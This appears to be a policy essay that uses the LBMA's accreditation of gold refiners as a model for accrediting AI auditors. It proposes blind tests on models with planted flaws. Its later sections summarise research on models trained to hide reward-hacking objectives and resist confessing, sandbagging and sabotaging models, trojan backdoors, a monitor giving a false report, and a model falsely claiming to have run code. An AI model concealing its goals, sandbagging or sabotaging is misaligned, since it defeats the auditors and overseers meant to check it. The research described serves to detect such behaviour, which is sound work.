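A hypothetical nonprofit is four years old, has 40 staff and has completed six evaluations in the past three years. Its annual budget is $12 million, half from donations and half from three AI developers that pay $3 million, $2 million and $1 million. It has $6 million in reserve, and its largest audit cost $1 million. The biggest client also gives it computing credits worth $1.5 million. In this example, the list keeper allows no client to provide more than 30% of an auditor's resources.

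| Condition | With the LBMA's requirements | With the converted requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Fails, a year too young | Passes, with over two years and six evaluations |
| Finances | Fails, with far less than £15 million | $1 million short of the $7 million needed |
| Insurance | Depends on what counts as sufficient | Passes if it has liability cover and passes a security inspection |
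| Owners and funders | Has no shareholders to check | Fails, because one client provides a third of its resources |
| Reference | A central bank is unlikely to know it | A government AI institute or university can write |
| First audit | Has no metal to trace | Needs an outside review of its conflict and security rules |

The converted conditions are easier to meet on age but stricter about clients. The largest client provides 25% of the nonprofit's budget in cash, which is within the limit. Counting the client's computing credits as income raises its share to $4.5 million of $13.5 million, or a third, which is over the limit. The nonprofit could fix this by refusing the credits and buying its own computing, which would use an eighth of its budget. A foundation's guarantee could cover the $1 million shortfall in reserves.

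A much lower limit would be unrealistic. METR names only five companies as past partners in its pilot risk assessments, so an auditor funded by fees will always depend heavily on a few clients. A 10% limit would in practice restrict the list to organisations with large donors or other lines of business.

The firm-wide figures also don't show whether the nonprofit has enough staff to audit a particular subject at a particular client. Suppose that six of the 40 employees work on biological risks, and two of them used to work for the largest client and still own its shares. Once those two step aside, four people remain to audit that client. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to a company. With only four people, the nonprofit would have nobody to rotate in. It may be a sound organisation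 that should not yet audit biological risks at that client.

### Listing the firm, the team or the individual

The Good Delivery List has a separate entry for each refinery. The LBMA therefore tested the bars and laboratory of Metalor's Hong Kong plant before adding it to the silver list in April 2026, even though the Metalor group already supplied one of the LBMA's Referees. Good work at one plant doesn't prove that a sister plant's furnaces and assayers are equally good. If a refiner moves, the LBMA requires at least a month's notice, a Supervisor to witness casting at the new site and a new round of monitoring within 12 months. It may also ask for a new application.

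In AI auditing, skill depends more on the people than on the site. A large consultancy could win accreditation because of a dozen specialists and keep it after they had all left. If the list named only the firm, their departure would be easy to miss.

Listing individuals would track skill more closely than listing firms. Kalkar and colleagues propose a certificate for evaluation professionals, perhaps renewed regularly, and would make a firm's status depend on its staff holding current ones. They acknowledge that neither the criteria nor the institutions to award the certificate exist yet. Certifying individuals would also not be enough, because one person usually cannot run a secure computing facility or pay to repeat a million-dollar audit, and may give in more easily to a client's pressure than an organisation with other clients and a board.

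In AI auditing, the closest equivalent to a refinery is a team within a firm that works on one subject. A list could name the firm as the responsible party, state the kinds of audit it may carry out, and record who leads each kind. When a lead left, the firm would have to report it, as a refiner reports a move, and could not start new audits of that kind until the list keeper had approved a successor. These reports would also make it easier to see when a developer hires an auditor's best people. The rule would burden small firms, where one resignation might stop a whole line of work, so the list keeper could let them borrow a qualified lead from elsewhere.

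Kalkar and colleagues likewise want approval to cover defined categories of work. A firm approved to evaluate AI tutors in schools, for example, would not automatically be approved to assess cyber capabilities. Where no firm has all the skills, they would permit a consortium with one lead organisation accountable for the result. Brundage and colleagues also support consortia. Joining one would let a five-person biology group take part without meeting every financial condition itself.

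### Entry conditions already written for AI auditors

New York has the most specific proposal for accrediting auditors of frontier developers. Two identical bills, the State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) and the State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), would make large frontier developers hire an outside verifier every year to check whether they had followed their own published safety frameworks. From January 2029, the verifier would need accreditation from a state office. According to the State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, that office sits within the Department of Financial Services and charges developers fees to cover its costs.

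The bill has two entry conditions. The verifier's people must have enough expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models, and the firm must be able to address conflicts of interest. The office could add others, such as a ban on verifiers' employees joining a developer for some time after they leave. It would have until July 2028 to write the details and would review them every year. The bill sets no minimum age, size or net worth for verifiers.

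Its rule on financial stakes is oddly stricter before accreditation begins than after. Until 2029, a developer could choose any verifier as long as neither had a stake in the other. After that, an accredited firm would only have to be able to "address" conflicts, so it could in principle hold a stake in a developer unless the office's own rules forbade it. The office would probably forbid this, but the legislature could simply extend the ban past 2029.

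Neither version has become law. The Senate version went to committee on 15 May 2026, the latest action listed in FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026), and the Assembly version went to committee on 29 July. New York's legislative session ends with the year, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce the bill.

California has enacted a scheme for designating "independent verification organizations", though no developer has to hire one. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish the criteria for designation by January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks and choose suitable methods, has technically skilled staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the company it assesses. Applicants must also say which benchmarks and methods they intend to use. As in New York, the law sets no minimum age or net worth for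 applicants. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, its law calls for auditors who are competent and financially independent of the developers, but names no body to decide who qualifies.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lets the developer decide who is qualified. External evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. A developer that searches early and finds nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, may go ahead without an external evaluation, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Very demanding standards for evaluators could therefore lead to fewer external evaluations.

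Evaluators have written a standard called AEF-1. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations whose public launch event is described in Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation, covering the evaluator's independence, its access and what it can disclose. A list keeper could require applicants to work only on those terms. It would still need to check their competence, because a firm can insist on excellent terms and do the work badly.

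ISO/IEC 42006:2025, the most conventional of these documents, covers firms that certify AI management systems, a company's policies and procedures for handling AI. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for certifiers of all kinds, which requires a certifier to show that it has adequate insurance or reserves for its liabilities but doesn't set an amount. That approach suits AI auditors better than the LBMA's £15 million, because a firm that only checks documents can do less damage than one that handles a secret AI model. But certifying that a company's procedures are orderly is quite different from judging how dangerous its AI model is, so a certifier approved under ISO/IEC 42006 would still have to prove that it can judge the danger.

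### High thresholds and the stepped route

The case for strict entry conditions is that a bad audit is much harder to spot than a bad bar, and may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. If weak firms can join the list, developers may also seek them out. Kalkar and colleagues recall that, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get a top credit rating from one agency would go to another. Keeping the least careful firms off the list would give developers fewer lenient auditors to turn to.

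Government designation did not stop the credit rating agencies from competing on leniency. Age and capital show that a firm has survived, but it may have done so by keeping its clients happy. In AI auditing, high financial thresholds might not favour today's specialist evaluators, because a large consultancy could meet them at once even if it knew little about frontier models. Anthropic has already worked with one large consultancy, Accenture, to set up an evaluation practice.

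A short list of auditors would also represent few points of view. Kalkar and colleagues describe the current pool of evaluators as small and closely connected to the developers, and cite a warning by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026) about an ideological "monoculture". Connecticut's pilot scheme allows at most five approved organisations. If all five shared a blind spot, the list would give it official backing. Mandatory audits are due in Illinois in 2028, and a shortage of auditors could mean hurried work.

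The sensible compromise is to be strict about security and independence, where a single failure can do lasting harm, and flexible about age, size and wealth. The LBMA's stepped route offers only limited help with these. It allows low production in the first two years, but the refiner must still reach the full 10 tonnes before applying. A refiner can manage this because it can sell gold without accreditation while it grows. But a new AI auditor may be unable to get the experience it needs for accreditation if the law reserves the main audits for accredited firms.

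An AI version would therefore have to admit firms before they had a full record. A newcomer could begin as a junior member of a consortium, with an accredited lead responsible for the report. It could then sign AAL-1 reports in one speciality while another auditor repeated part of the work for each. After three satisfactory audits, the list keeper could remove the extra checks. Every report would need to state which stage the firm had reached, or buyers might mistake provisional approval for full accreditation.

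Supervision would be expensive, and the supervisors would often be the newcomer's rivals, who would have a reason to find fault. The LBMA hides applicants' names from its Referees, but an auditor working inside another firm's consortium cannot be anonymous. The list keeper would have to choose the supervisors itself and let newcomers challenge their findings. Kalkar and colleagues also propose setting aside part of a fund, financed by AI companies, for training, skills tests and other help for new entrants.

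The hypothetical nonprofit could start on this route once it had made up the shortfall in its reserves and reduced its dependence on its largest client. Because it has already completed six evaluations, it could reasonably skip the consortium stage in its strongest subject. Its biologists could join another firm's audits until there were enough of them to lead their own.

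## Testing applicants on samples with known answers

A refiner can meet every entry condition and still be bad at measuring gold. The LBMA therefore sends applicants samples whose fineness it already knows, then has Referees examine the applicants' own bars. An accrediting body could test AI auditors similarly, by giving them models with a deliberately planted flaw. Researchers have run several such exercises since 2025, mostly to find out which auditing methods work. Their results suggest that the test is feasible but good samples are hard to make.

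### The LBMA's two stages

In the first stage, the LBMA sends a gold applicant 24 samples of about five grams each, marked only with code numbers. Their fineness ranges from about 995.0 to 999.9. The applicant has ten working days to assay them and report the results, and if it misses the deadline it may lose its application and its fee. Refiners that produce only 999.9 gold must still assay samples from the whole range. Silver applicants get ten samples and five days.

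The permitted error depends on the sample's purity. For samples of 999.5 or above, the applicant's result must be within 0.05 parts per thousand of the reference value. Below 999.5 the tolerance is 0.15, so for a sample with a reference value of 996.73, any result from 996.58 to 996.88 is acceptable. An applicant can still pass with up to three results outside these limits, as long as none is wrong by more than 0.25 and the whole set shows no significant bias.

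The bias rule deals with a laboratory that is always slightly wrong in the same direction. Suppose it overstates the gold content of every sample by 0.10 parts per thousand. For samples below 999.5 fineness, each result is within tolerance, but the refiner would credit every 400-ounce bar with 0.04 ounces of gold that isn't there. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of bars, but this one adds up. The LBMA checks for bias by looking at all the results together, though it gives no numerical limit, and in marginal cases it may ask for the details of every trial.

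An applicant that passes then has four weeks to deliver five bars to a London vault. One carries the refinery's usual stamp, and the other four carry only a code from the LBMA, so the assayers cannot tell who made them. After a visual inspection at the vault, the LBMA sends two of the coded bars to each of two Referees. Each Referee weighs both bars and assays small samples cut or drilled from them. It then melts one bar completely and assays the melt, which would reveal any less pure metal that the samples missed. It keeps the other bar in reserve and analyses a piece of it for impurities.

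Neither side knows the other's identity during the test. Under the LBMA's procedures, the Referees learn the applicant's name only after it has passed. But speakers at the LBMA's 2025 conference said that Referees never learn the name, according to Mining Weekly's *South Africa’s Rand Refinery is world-leading gold market referee, LBMA highlights*.

### Where the right answers come from

The "known" fineness of a reference sample comes from assays. One Referee makes the sample, at least two others assay it as a check, and the LBMA calculates the reference value from the results of at least three Referees. The LBMA therefore judges applicants against the Referees' combined results, which is fair only if the Referees assay more accurately than the applicants.

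When the LBMA began recruiting new Referees in 2002, all the candidates were already listed for both gold and silver, but they were not yet good enough for the role. The LBMA asked each candidate to make and assay 16 gold and eight silver samples of at least a kilogram each, using any method the candidate preferred. The candidates then cut small test pieces from these samples and sent them to the LBMA, which had other candidates, and sometimes existing Referees, cross-check them. The checks were double-blind, so no candidate knew whose sample it was assaying.

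In the first round, some laboratories were less precise than others, and some of the sample bars did not seem to have the same fineness throughout. These problems are hard to tell apart because both lead to conflicting results for supposedly identical metal. In the second round, the LBMA told the candidates how to prepare their samples and how precise their fire assays had to be.

Making a kilogram of perfectly uniform gold is hard. For example, a rolling mill that is not completely clean can press foreign particles into the surface. The candidates therefore assayed every part of each finished sample, and two other laboratories cross-checked it, which typically came to 50 or 60 trials per sample. In total, they carried out 7,319 fire assays of gold. The LBMA let only its chief executive and an independent technical consultant see the complete data.

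An accrediting body for AI auditors should also expect to learn as much about its samples as about the applicants in the first round. Rejecting anyone based on those results would be unwise.

### An anonymous test every year

The LBMA also runs a voluntary test each year, the *Proficiency Testing Scheme*, which began with gold in 2012. Each laboratory assays a single piece of gold and sends its result to Fapas, an outside firm that specialises in such comparisons. Fapas publishes all the results under code numbers and tells each laboratory only its own code. The scheme is better evidence of ordinary work than the compulsory retests of listed refiners, because the LBMA asks participants to work as they normally would, whereas it expects laboratories to make "extra-special efforts" in the retests.

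Fapas expresses each result as a z-score, z = (x − X) / σ, where x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value and σ is the standard deviation of the results. *Proficiency Testing* (Harby, 2019) classes a score between −2 and 2 as normal, one between 2 and 3 in either direction as a warning, and one beyond 3 in either direction as a reason to act. If the assigned value is 995.07 and the standard deviation is 0.06, a laboratory that reports 995.22 scores 2.5, a warning. The same error of 0.15 would only just be acceptable in the test for new applicants.

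Hinds, in *A Brief History of the Proficiency Testing Scheme*, reviews the gold results from 2012 to 2022. At least 85% of listed refiners' laboratories had a normal score in every year except 2017, when only 30 of 48 did. Hinds thinks the test samples that year were probably uneven. A bad batch could therefore make good laboratories look incompetent, even when experienced Referees make the samples. Laboratories outside the Good Delivery List have generally done worse. In 2021, for example, three of eight had normal scores, compared with 35 of 37 listed ones.

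These results also suggest that allowing applicants three misses is less generous than it sounds. In 2018 and 2019, on gold of about 999.7 and 999.5, fire assay results had a standard deviation of just under 0.04. If the errors follow a normal curve, nearly a fifth of fire assay results would fall outside the ±0.05 that applicants must meet at that purity. Spectrographic results had a standard deviation of only about 0.015, so they would almost never miss by that much. An applicant that prefers fire assay has to be more precise than the typical participant, perhaps by averaging more trials.

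According to the LBMA, 71 laboratories took part in the scheme in 2025, and a record 76 signed up for 2026, including those of every Referee and Supervisor. AI auditing could use a similar anonymous round even before anyone sets up an accreditation scheme. Auditors could learn how well they performed without risking their reputations, and the spread of their answers would help a list keeper choose a realistic pass mark.

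### Auditing a model with a planted flaw

The AI equivalent of a reference sample is a model trained to misbehave in a particular way. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues proposed testing auditors on such models and called the exercise an "auditing game". They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores for its answers without doing what its developers intended. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective.

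That was a promising start, but three successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. All the teams also studied the same model, so a team that succeeded might have failed on a different one. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that the exercise is hard to repeat, because auditors who know the answer can't play again and there are too few experts to form new teams. Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the game. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

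Sheshadri and colleagues went on to build a much larger collection of 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 planted behaviours between them. The behaviours include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and, harder to spot, giving nothing but praise to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56. Before the training against confessing, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts. They report that the more effective method reduced this to about 2%.

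The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind today's best. It questioned each model at length and then submitted ten guesses, and another AI model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model with each of 13 sets of tools, 11,648 audits in total. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. With the best set of tools, which had an extra AI model write many different passages for the audited model to continue, it succeeded 58.0% of the time.

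The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the audited model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest type of training and 22.2% for the hardest. A list keeper would therefore need to measure how hard each sample model was to audit before setting a pass mark. It could then mix easy and hard models, much as the LBMA tests applicants on gold of different purities.

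The marking would also have to be stricter than in AuditBench, where the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A refiner must give one figure for each sample of gold. An audit report that lists ten possible faults, at most one of them real, would be of little use to a government deciding whether to buy the system.

Some models may lack the behaviour that was meant to be planted in them. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 AuditBench models from a parallel set that uses a smaller base model, Qwen3-14B. To qualify for their experiment, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to provoke it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than the unaltered Qwen model, even after allowing for chance. Only seven of the 13 qualified. An auditor who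 found nothing wrong with one of the other six might have been right. The LBMA had the same problem with its first gold samples, and the remedy is also to have several independent laboratories check each sample before any applicant sees it.

### How much 24 samples can prove

A list keeper could copy the LBMA's rule by giving each applicant 24 models and allowing three misses. If an auditor misses each planted flaw with probability p, independently across models, its chance of passing is the sum, for k from 0 to 3, of C(24, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(24 − k), where C(24, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of 24.

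| Share of flaws the auditor misses | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 30% | 4% |

The rule separates good auditors from poor ones well, but gives little information about those in the middle. An auditor that misses 15% of flaws has a roughly even chance of passing. The best set-up in AuditBench, which has a 58% success rate, would pass about once in 500 attempts, so either the samples would have to be easier than AuditBench's or the auditors much better than its agent.

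A smaller test is less reliable. With ten models and one miss allowed, an auditor that misses 5% of flaws passes 91% of the time, and an auditor that misses 30% passes 15% of the time. With five models and no misses allowed, they pass 77% and 17% of the time.

All these figures assume that the results are independent, which they probably wouldn't be. In AuditBench, the agent without special tools identified excessive concern for animals in 60 out of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 out of 64. An auditor that doesn't think to look for a behaviour will tend to miss it in every model that has it. In the extreme case, the 24 models might cover only six behaviours, with four versions of each, and the auditor would find either all four versions of a behaviour or none. Missing one behaviour would then mean four misses and a failed test. An auditor that misses 5% of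 behaviours would pass only 74% of the time, and one that misses 30% would pass 12% of the time. The list keeper should therefore use as many different behaviours as it can, even if that means fewer models.

### Why some of the models should be clean

If every model in the test has a planted flaw, an auditor that only has to say whether something is wrong can get full marks by always saying yes. Requiring it to describe the flaw makes this harder but still doesn't measure false alarms, which matter a great deal when serious flaws are rare. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 50 out of every 1,000 models are seriously flawed, it will raise 45 true alarms and 95 false ones.

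*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute that included benign models. One team prepared five models, two sandbagging (hiding their abilities during a test) and three benign, and did its best to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three benign models, and the only model they were confident enough to recommend for use was a sandbagger. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two of the five right. In each round, they classified one of the two sandbagging models correctly, so a test without benign models would have concealed their main weakness.

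A later exercise at Anthropic went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent tested all five. One of the researchers, who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then read the results and identified all five models correctly within two hours. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 attempts. The agent's reports and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, so the human reader was essential. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, which made the task much easier than the British one.

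Clean models should be added to the models with planted flaws, rather than replace some of them. Suppose the list keeper uses 12 of each and still allows three errors in total. An auditor that misses 30% of flaws but raises false alarms only 5% of the time would pass about 36% of the time, compared with 4% when all 24 models were flawed. The list keeper could avoid this by using 24 of each and allowing three errors in each group, but that would double the work.

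A more basic difficulty is that nobody can certify that a "clean" model is free of hidden flaws, only that nobody planted any in it. The US intelligence community's research agency ran into this problem in TrojAI, a programme to detect "trojans", hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models for the programme's tests, about half of them with trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes false alarms as a major problem throughout. Models can also develop similar weaknesses on their own, for example by learning to associate cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit these in the same way as planted ones. Even Anthropic's benign models gave the auditor some reason for suspicion. One of them, acting as a monitor, produced a clearly false and misleading report.

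A list keeper can manage this by asking narrower questions, such as whether a model sabotages code in a defined set of circumstances. Several strong auditors could examine each clean model before the test, as the Referees do with gold. If an applicant still reports an unexpected flaw, the list keeper should ask for the evidence and have someone else try to reproduce the flaw. If they succeed, the list keeper should credit the applicant and correct the answer key.

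### Planted flaws and natural ones

An auditor might pass the test by recognising signs of the planting itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had been given traits or false beliefs through extra training. They compared each model's internal activity with that of the original model while both read the first few words of unrelated text. The differences revealed what the extra training had been about. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. An auditor who relied on such traces might do very well in the test but find nothing in an ordinary commercial model.

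Mixing ordinary text into the extra training mostly removed the traces, although it sometimes weakened the planted trait. The method also needs the original model for comparison, so a list keeper could withhold that model or choose one that isn't public. If the list keeper also added clean models with equally narrow but harmless extra training, signs of tampering would no longer reveal which models had a planted trait.

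Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that the people who made their models were trying to defeat the auditors, and that accidental flaws might be easier to detect. So a score on planted flaws could overstate or understate an auditor's skill in real work.

The best remedy is to include some natural flaws that other people have already found. Kane and colleagues used two. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress after several rounds of conversation, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to. In their tests, ordinary prompts did not elicit the false claims, and only a large automated search had found prompts that did. A list keeper would need unpublished examples, perhaps flaws that developers had found and fixed before release. The developers' staff would know the answers, so any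 who later joined an auditing firm would have to sit out the test.

If the test included too few natural flaws, failing it would be more informative than passing it. An auditor that repeatedly misses planted flaws of moderate difficulty is unlikely to do well with subtle natural ones, but finding all the planted flaws shows only that an auditor can use its tools competently.

### Keeping the samples secret and up to date

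It is hard to cheat on a test that uses gold samples. The applicant receives coded pieces, and Mining Weekly reports that the Referees choose a new composition for each yearly test, so knowing last year's answers doesn't help. A behaviour planted in a model is much easier to leak, because one sentence can reveal it. Anyone can download the AuditBench models and their training data, so they are good for practice but can't serve as a secret test. Anthropic acknowledges that it developed its agents on the same game it later used to score them, which may have inflated the results.

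TrojAI kept its test models secret by having contestants submit their detection software, which NIST ran on machines with no internet access. That works for automated tools, but a human auditor has to see the model and will remember it. The list keeper would therefore have to hold the test on its own computers, impose confidentiality and retire each model after a few uses. It should also vary the behaviours auditors must find, because otherwise those who have taken the test will tell their colleagues what to look for.

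Making new models of the AuditBench type takes relatively little work. Sheshadri and colleagues used AI to generate the training material for each behaviour, either 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents. The bigger problem is that the underlying models go out of date. Llama 3.3 is far behind the systems that accredited auditors would examine, and skill at questioning it may not carry over to them. TrojAI is an even clearer example, since only 194 of its 19,264 models were large language models, the largest of these had 9 billion parameters, and detection methods that worked on images often failed on text.

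Up-to-date samples would require the developers' help, since only they can retrain their best models. Anthropic has shown that this is possible by making its saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a recent model at the time. But a developer that made the samples could pass the answers to an auditor it favoured. The list keeper should therefore choose the behaviours itself, do the training on the developer's premises with as few of the developer's staff as possible, and use models from several companies.

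### What the test would cost

The British exercise took 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 each. At that rate, 24 models would take 1,152 person-hours, more than seven weeks of full-time work for a team of four. The auditors also had time to prepare their methods beforehand, and they still got most of the answers wrong. After the automated agent had generated about 2,100 transcripts, the Anthropic researcher needed at most two hours for five models, a rate of less than ten hours for 24. Twenty-four complete AAL-1 audits would be too expensive, at $7 million to $14 million per applicant based on the prices that Brundage and colleagues guess.

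A more practical test might consist of 20 short exercises, each on a different model. Ten models would have planted flaws and ten would not, and an auditor could make one error in each group and still pass. At eight person-hours per model, a team of four could finish in a week. An auditor that was wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of model would pass about 84% of the time. One that missed 30% of flaws but rarely raised false alarms would pass about 14% of the time. The list keeper could let those who failed try again with new models, though every retake would give weak auditors another chance to pass. Short exercises would favour auditors with good automated tools over those who do their best work slowly, so they shouldn't be the whole test.

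A second stage modelled on the LBMA's could complete the test. After the short exercises, each applicant could spend several weeks examining one model and a mock set of company records, then write a full audit report. The list keeper could plant errors in the records too, such as a safety test dated after the release it was supposed to precede. Such errors are easy to create and have definite answers. Two established auditors would then assess the report without knowing who wrote it.

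Accreditors could borrow part of their marking scheme from Taylor and colleagues' auditing game. To win outright, auditors had to give each guilty model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model at most 50%. They also had to score at least four out of seven for how clearly their evidence supported each accusation, so correct guesses alone were not enough.

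## Reassessing those already on the list

Passing the entrance tests shows only that a refiner could do the work at the time. The LBMA therefore retests every listed refiner, including the Referees, every three years in a programme called Proactive Monitoring. It also reviews each refiner's output and finances every year and requires advance notice of certain changes. A list of AI auditors would need similar checks much more often, because an AI auditor's tests can go out of date within months, while the work of assaying gold changes little in three years.

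### A sample from the furnace

Proactive Monitoring began in 2004, according to the LBMA (2005), and is mainly meant to reassure buyers about the quality of listed bars. Under the LBMA's current rules, each round starts with an email to the refiner, which has ten working days to acknowledge it, a month to begin and six months to finish. The LBMA may allow more time, for example for a holiday shutdown. The next round is due three years after the notice arrives, even if the refiner finishes late.

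The refiner appoints a Supervisor, whose representative watches staff take a "dip sample" of molten gold from a normal production melt just before casting. The gold must have a fineness between 995.0 and 999.0. Purer gold wouldn't show whether the refiner can do a fire assay, because laboratories can measure it by spectrographic analysis alone. Staff cast the sample and cut it into eight pieces of about 10 grams each.

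The Supervisor seals two of the pieces and sends them to the LBMA, which passes them, without naming the refiner, to two Referees chosen by rota. The refiner assays a third piece and keeps the other five under seal as spares. It has four working days to report its result. It may run as many trials as it normally does, while each Referee runs at least six. The Supervisor's report also covers the intended use of the metal. The Supervisor must also watch the refiner cast bars, unless the refiner regularly supplies London or another recognised market.

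For gold, the refiner passes if its result is within 0.15 parts per thousand of the Referees'. A difference of 0.16 to 0.25 is a borderline failure, and anything larger is a fail.

Suppose a refiner reports 997.40 and the Referees find 997.60. Because the results differ by 0.20, the LBMA asks the refiner to open one of the sealed spares, assay it and report within five working days. A second result of 997.57 would suggest that the first was a slip, and the LBMA might well accept the new result, whereas 997.41 would suggest a fault in the refiner's laboratory. The LBMA looks at all the results together, with outside technical advice if necessary. If it is still not satisfied, the refiner has a month to arrange a new dip sample, which normally goes to two different Referees. A refiner whose first result was wrong by more than 0.25 goes straight to the new dip sample.

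If the refiner is 0.20 too low again, the LBMA can still pass it after considering all the evidence, or it can send a set of reference samples like those for new applicants. A refiner that does badly on these must apply for listing again. It normally stays on the list in the meantime, unless it has failed very badly. The refiner in this example gets four chances to show that it can assay accurately: the first piece, the spare, the second melt and the reference samples.

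A refiner that credits a 400-ounce bar with 0.08 ounces less gold than the bar contains harms only itself. The LBMA still applies the same limits to understatement and overstatement, because it is testing whether the refiner can measure. An AI auditor's false alarms count as errors for the same reason.

Since January 2026, the LBMA's rules have required immediate suspension of a refinery that fails two consecutive rounds of monitoring. The 2025 rules had no such provision. It is not entirely clear what counts as a round. If it means the whole three-yearly exercise, the second failure could come years after the first. If it means a single dip sample, the refiner in the example might be suspended before it received the reference samples. A list of AI auditors should avoid this ambiguity, because a suspended auditor may be halfway through several audits.

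### Refiners that make only the purest gold

Some refineries produce no gold below 999.9, so they have no suitable melt to sample. The LBMA accepts that making a special batch of less pure gold would be disruptive, so these refiners can buy a set of six reference samples covering the range from 995.0 upwards, as the LBMA's *Proactive Monitoring* explains. They have six working days to measure the samples by corrected fire assay. The tolerances are the same as for new applicants, but only one result may fall outside them instead of three.

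This option could suit AI auditors whose ordinary work is too confidential for the list keeper to sample. A firm that works only for a government's security services, for example, could examine prepared models instead. But six models would be too few. An auditor that misses 30% of planted flaws, independently across models, has a 42% chance of missing at most one of the six, but only a 4% chance of passing the 24-model test, which allows three misses. The LBMA can use just six pieces of gold because each assay produces a number, and the size of the error is informative even when the refiner passes, whereas a test on a prepared model shows only whether the auditor found the flaw.

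The substitute also doesn't test how the refiner makes its gold, since the LBMA supplies the samples. An auditor that took only prepared tests would likewise not be checked on how it handles real clients and incomplete records. The list keeper should therefore ask to see at least some of the auditor's ordinary work, even if the list keeper's inspectors need a security clearance to see it.

### The yearly review

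Each refiner reports its output and its audited tangible net worth to the LBMA within three months of the end of its financial year. The minimums are the same as for new applicants, and the LBMA keeps the figures confidential.

The LBMA reviews a refiner's figures as a three-year moving average, to allow for temporary trouble. After one year below a threshold it puts the refiner on a watch list, after two in a row it informs the refiner, and after three the refiner must submit a plan to recover. A refiner without a plan could move to the Former List. Suppose a gold refiner produces 16, 12, 8 and 7 tonnes in successive years. Its output falls below the 10-tonne minimum in the third year, but its average is still 12 tonnes that year and drops to 9 in the fourth. The refiner must itself report any substantial and sustained fall without delay, along with the reasons and a likely date of recovery.

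For AI auditors, averaging makes sense for the number of audits, which may fall in a year when one large audit takes up most of the staff, but averaging would be a mistake for dependence on a client. If the largest client's share of an auditor's resources rises from 20% to 25% and then to 42%, the three-year average is only 29%. The auditor would meet the 30% limit in the earlier worked example just when it had the most reason to please the client. The list keeper should use the latest figure for this measure and ask auditors to report within weeks if they cross the limit.

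### Changes that need an early review

A refiner must also give a month's notice before it changes its ownership or processes, as it must before it moves. If it doesn't give notice, the bars it makes between the change and the LBMA's approval may lose their Good Delivery status. The LBMA can also remove a refiner whose new owners cannot show that they are respectable.

A refiner could keep the same assayers, produce gold of the same purity and still start making unacceptable bars because it installed a new furnace. Mining Weekly reported from the LBMA's 2025 conference that bars from continuous induction furnaces often contain tiny internal holes, which are almost never found in conventionally cast bars. Both the LBMA and London vaults have rejected bars for this reason. The LBMA requires any refiner to submit a proposal before converting to such a method, and may ask for two trial bars to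 inspect at the refiner's expense.

METR made a comparable change in January 2026, when it revised the tests it uses to estimate time horizons, or how long a task AI models can complete. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved to different testing software. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though the models had not changed. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, which were very wide, but a reader who compared one model's old estimate with another's new one could have been badly misled.

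METR handled the change well. It ran several models under both the old and the new software, published the differences and found that the new tasks and random variation mattered more than the software. A list keeper could require the same comparison from every accredited auditor that replaces a main method. One practical obstacle is access to old models. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier set, partly because some were no longer publicly available, so auditors would need developers to keep a few old models accessible.

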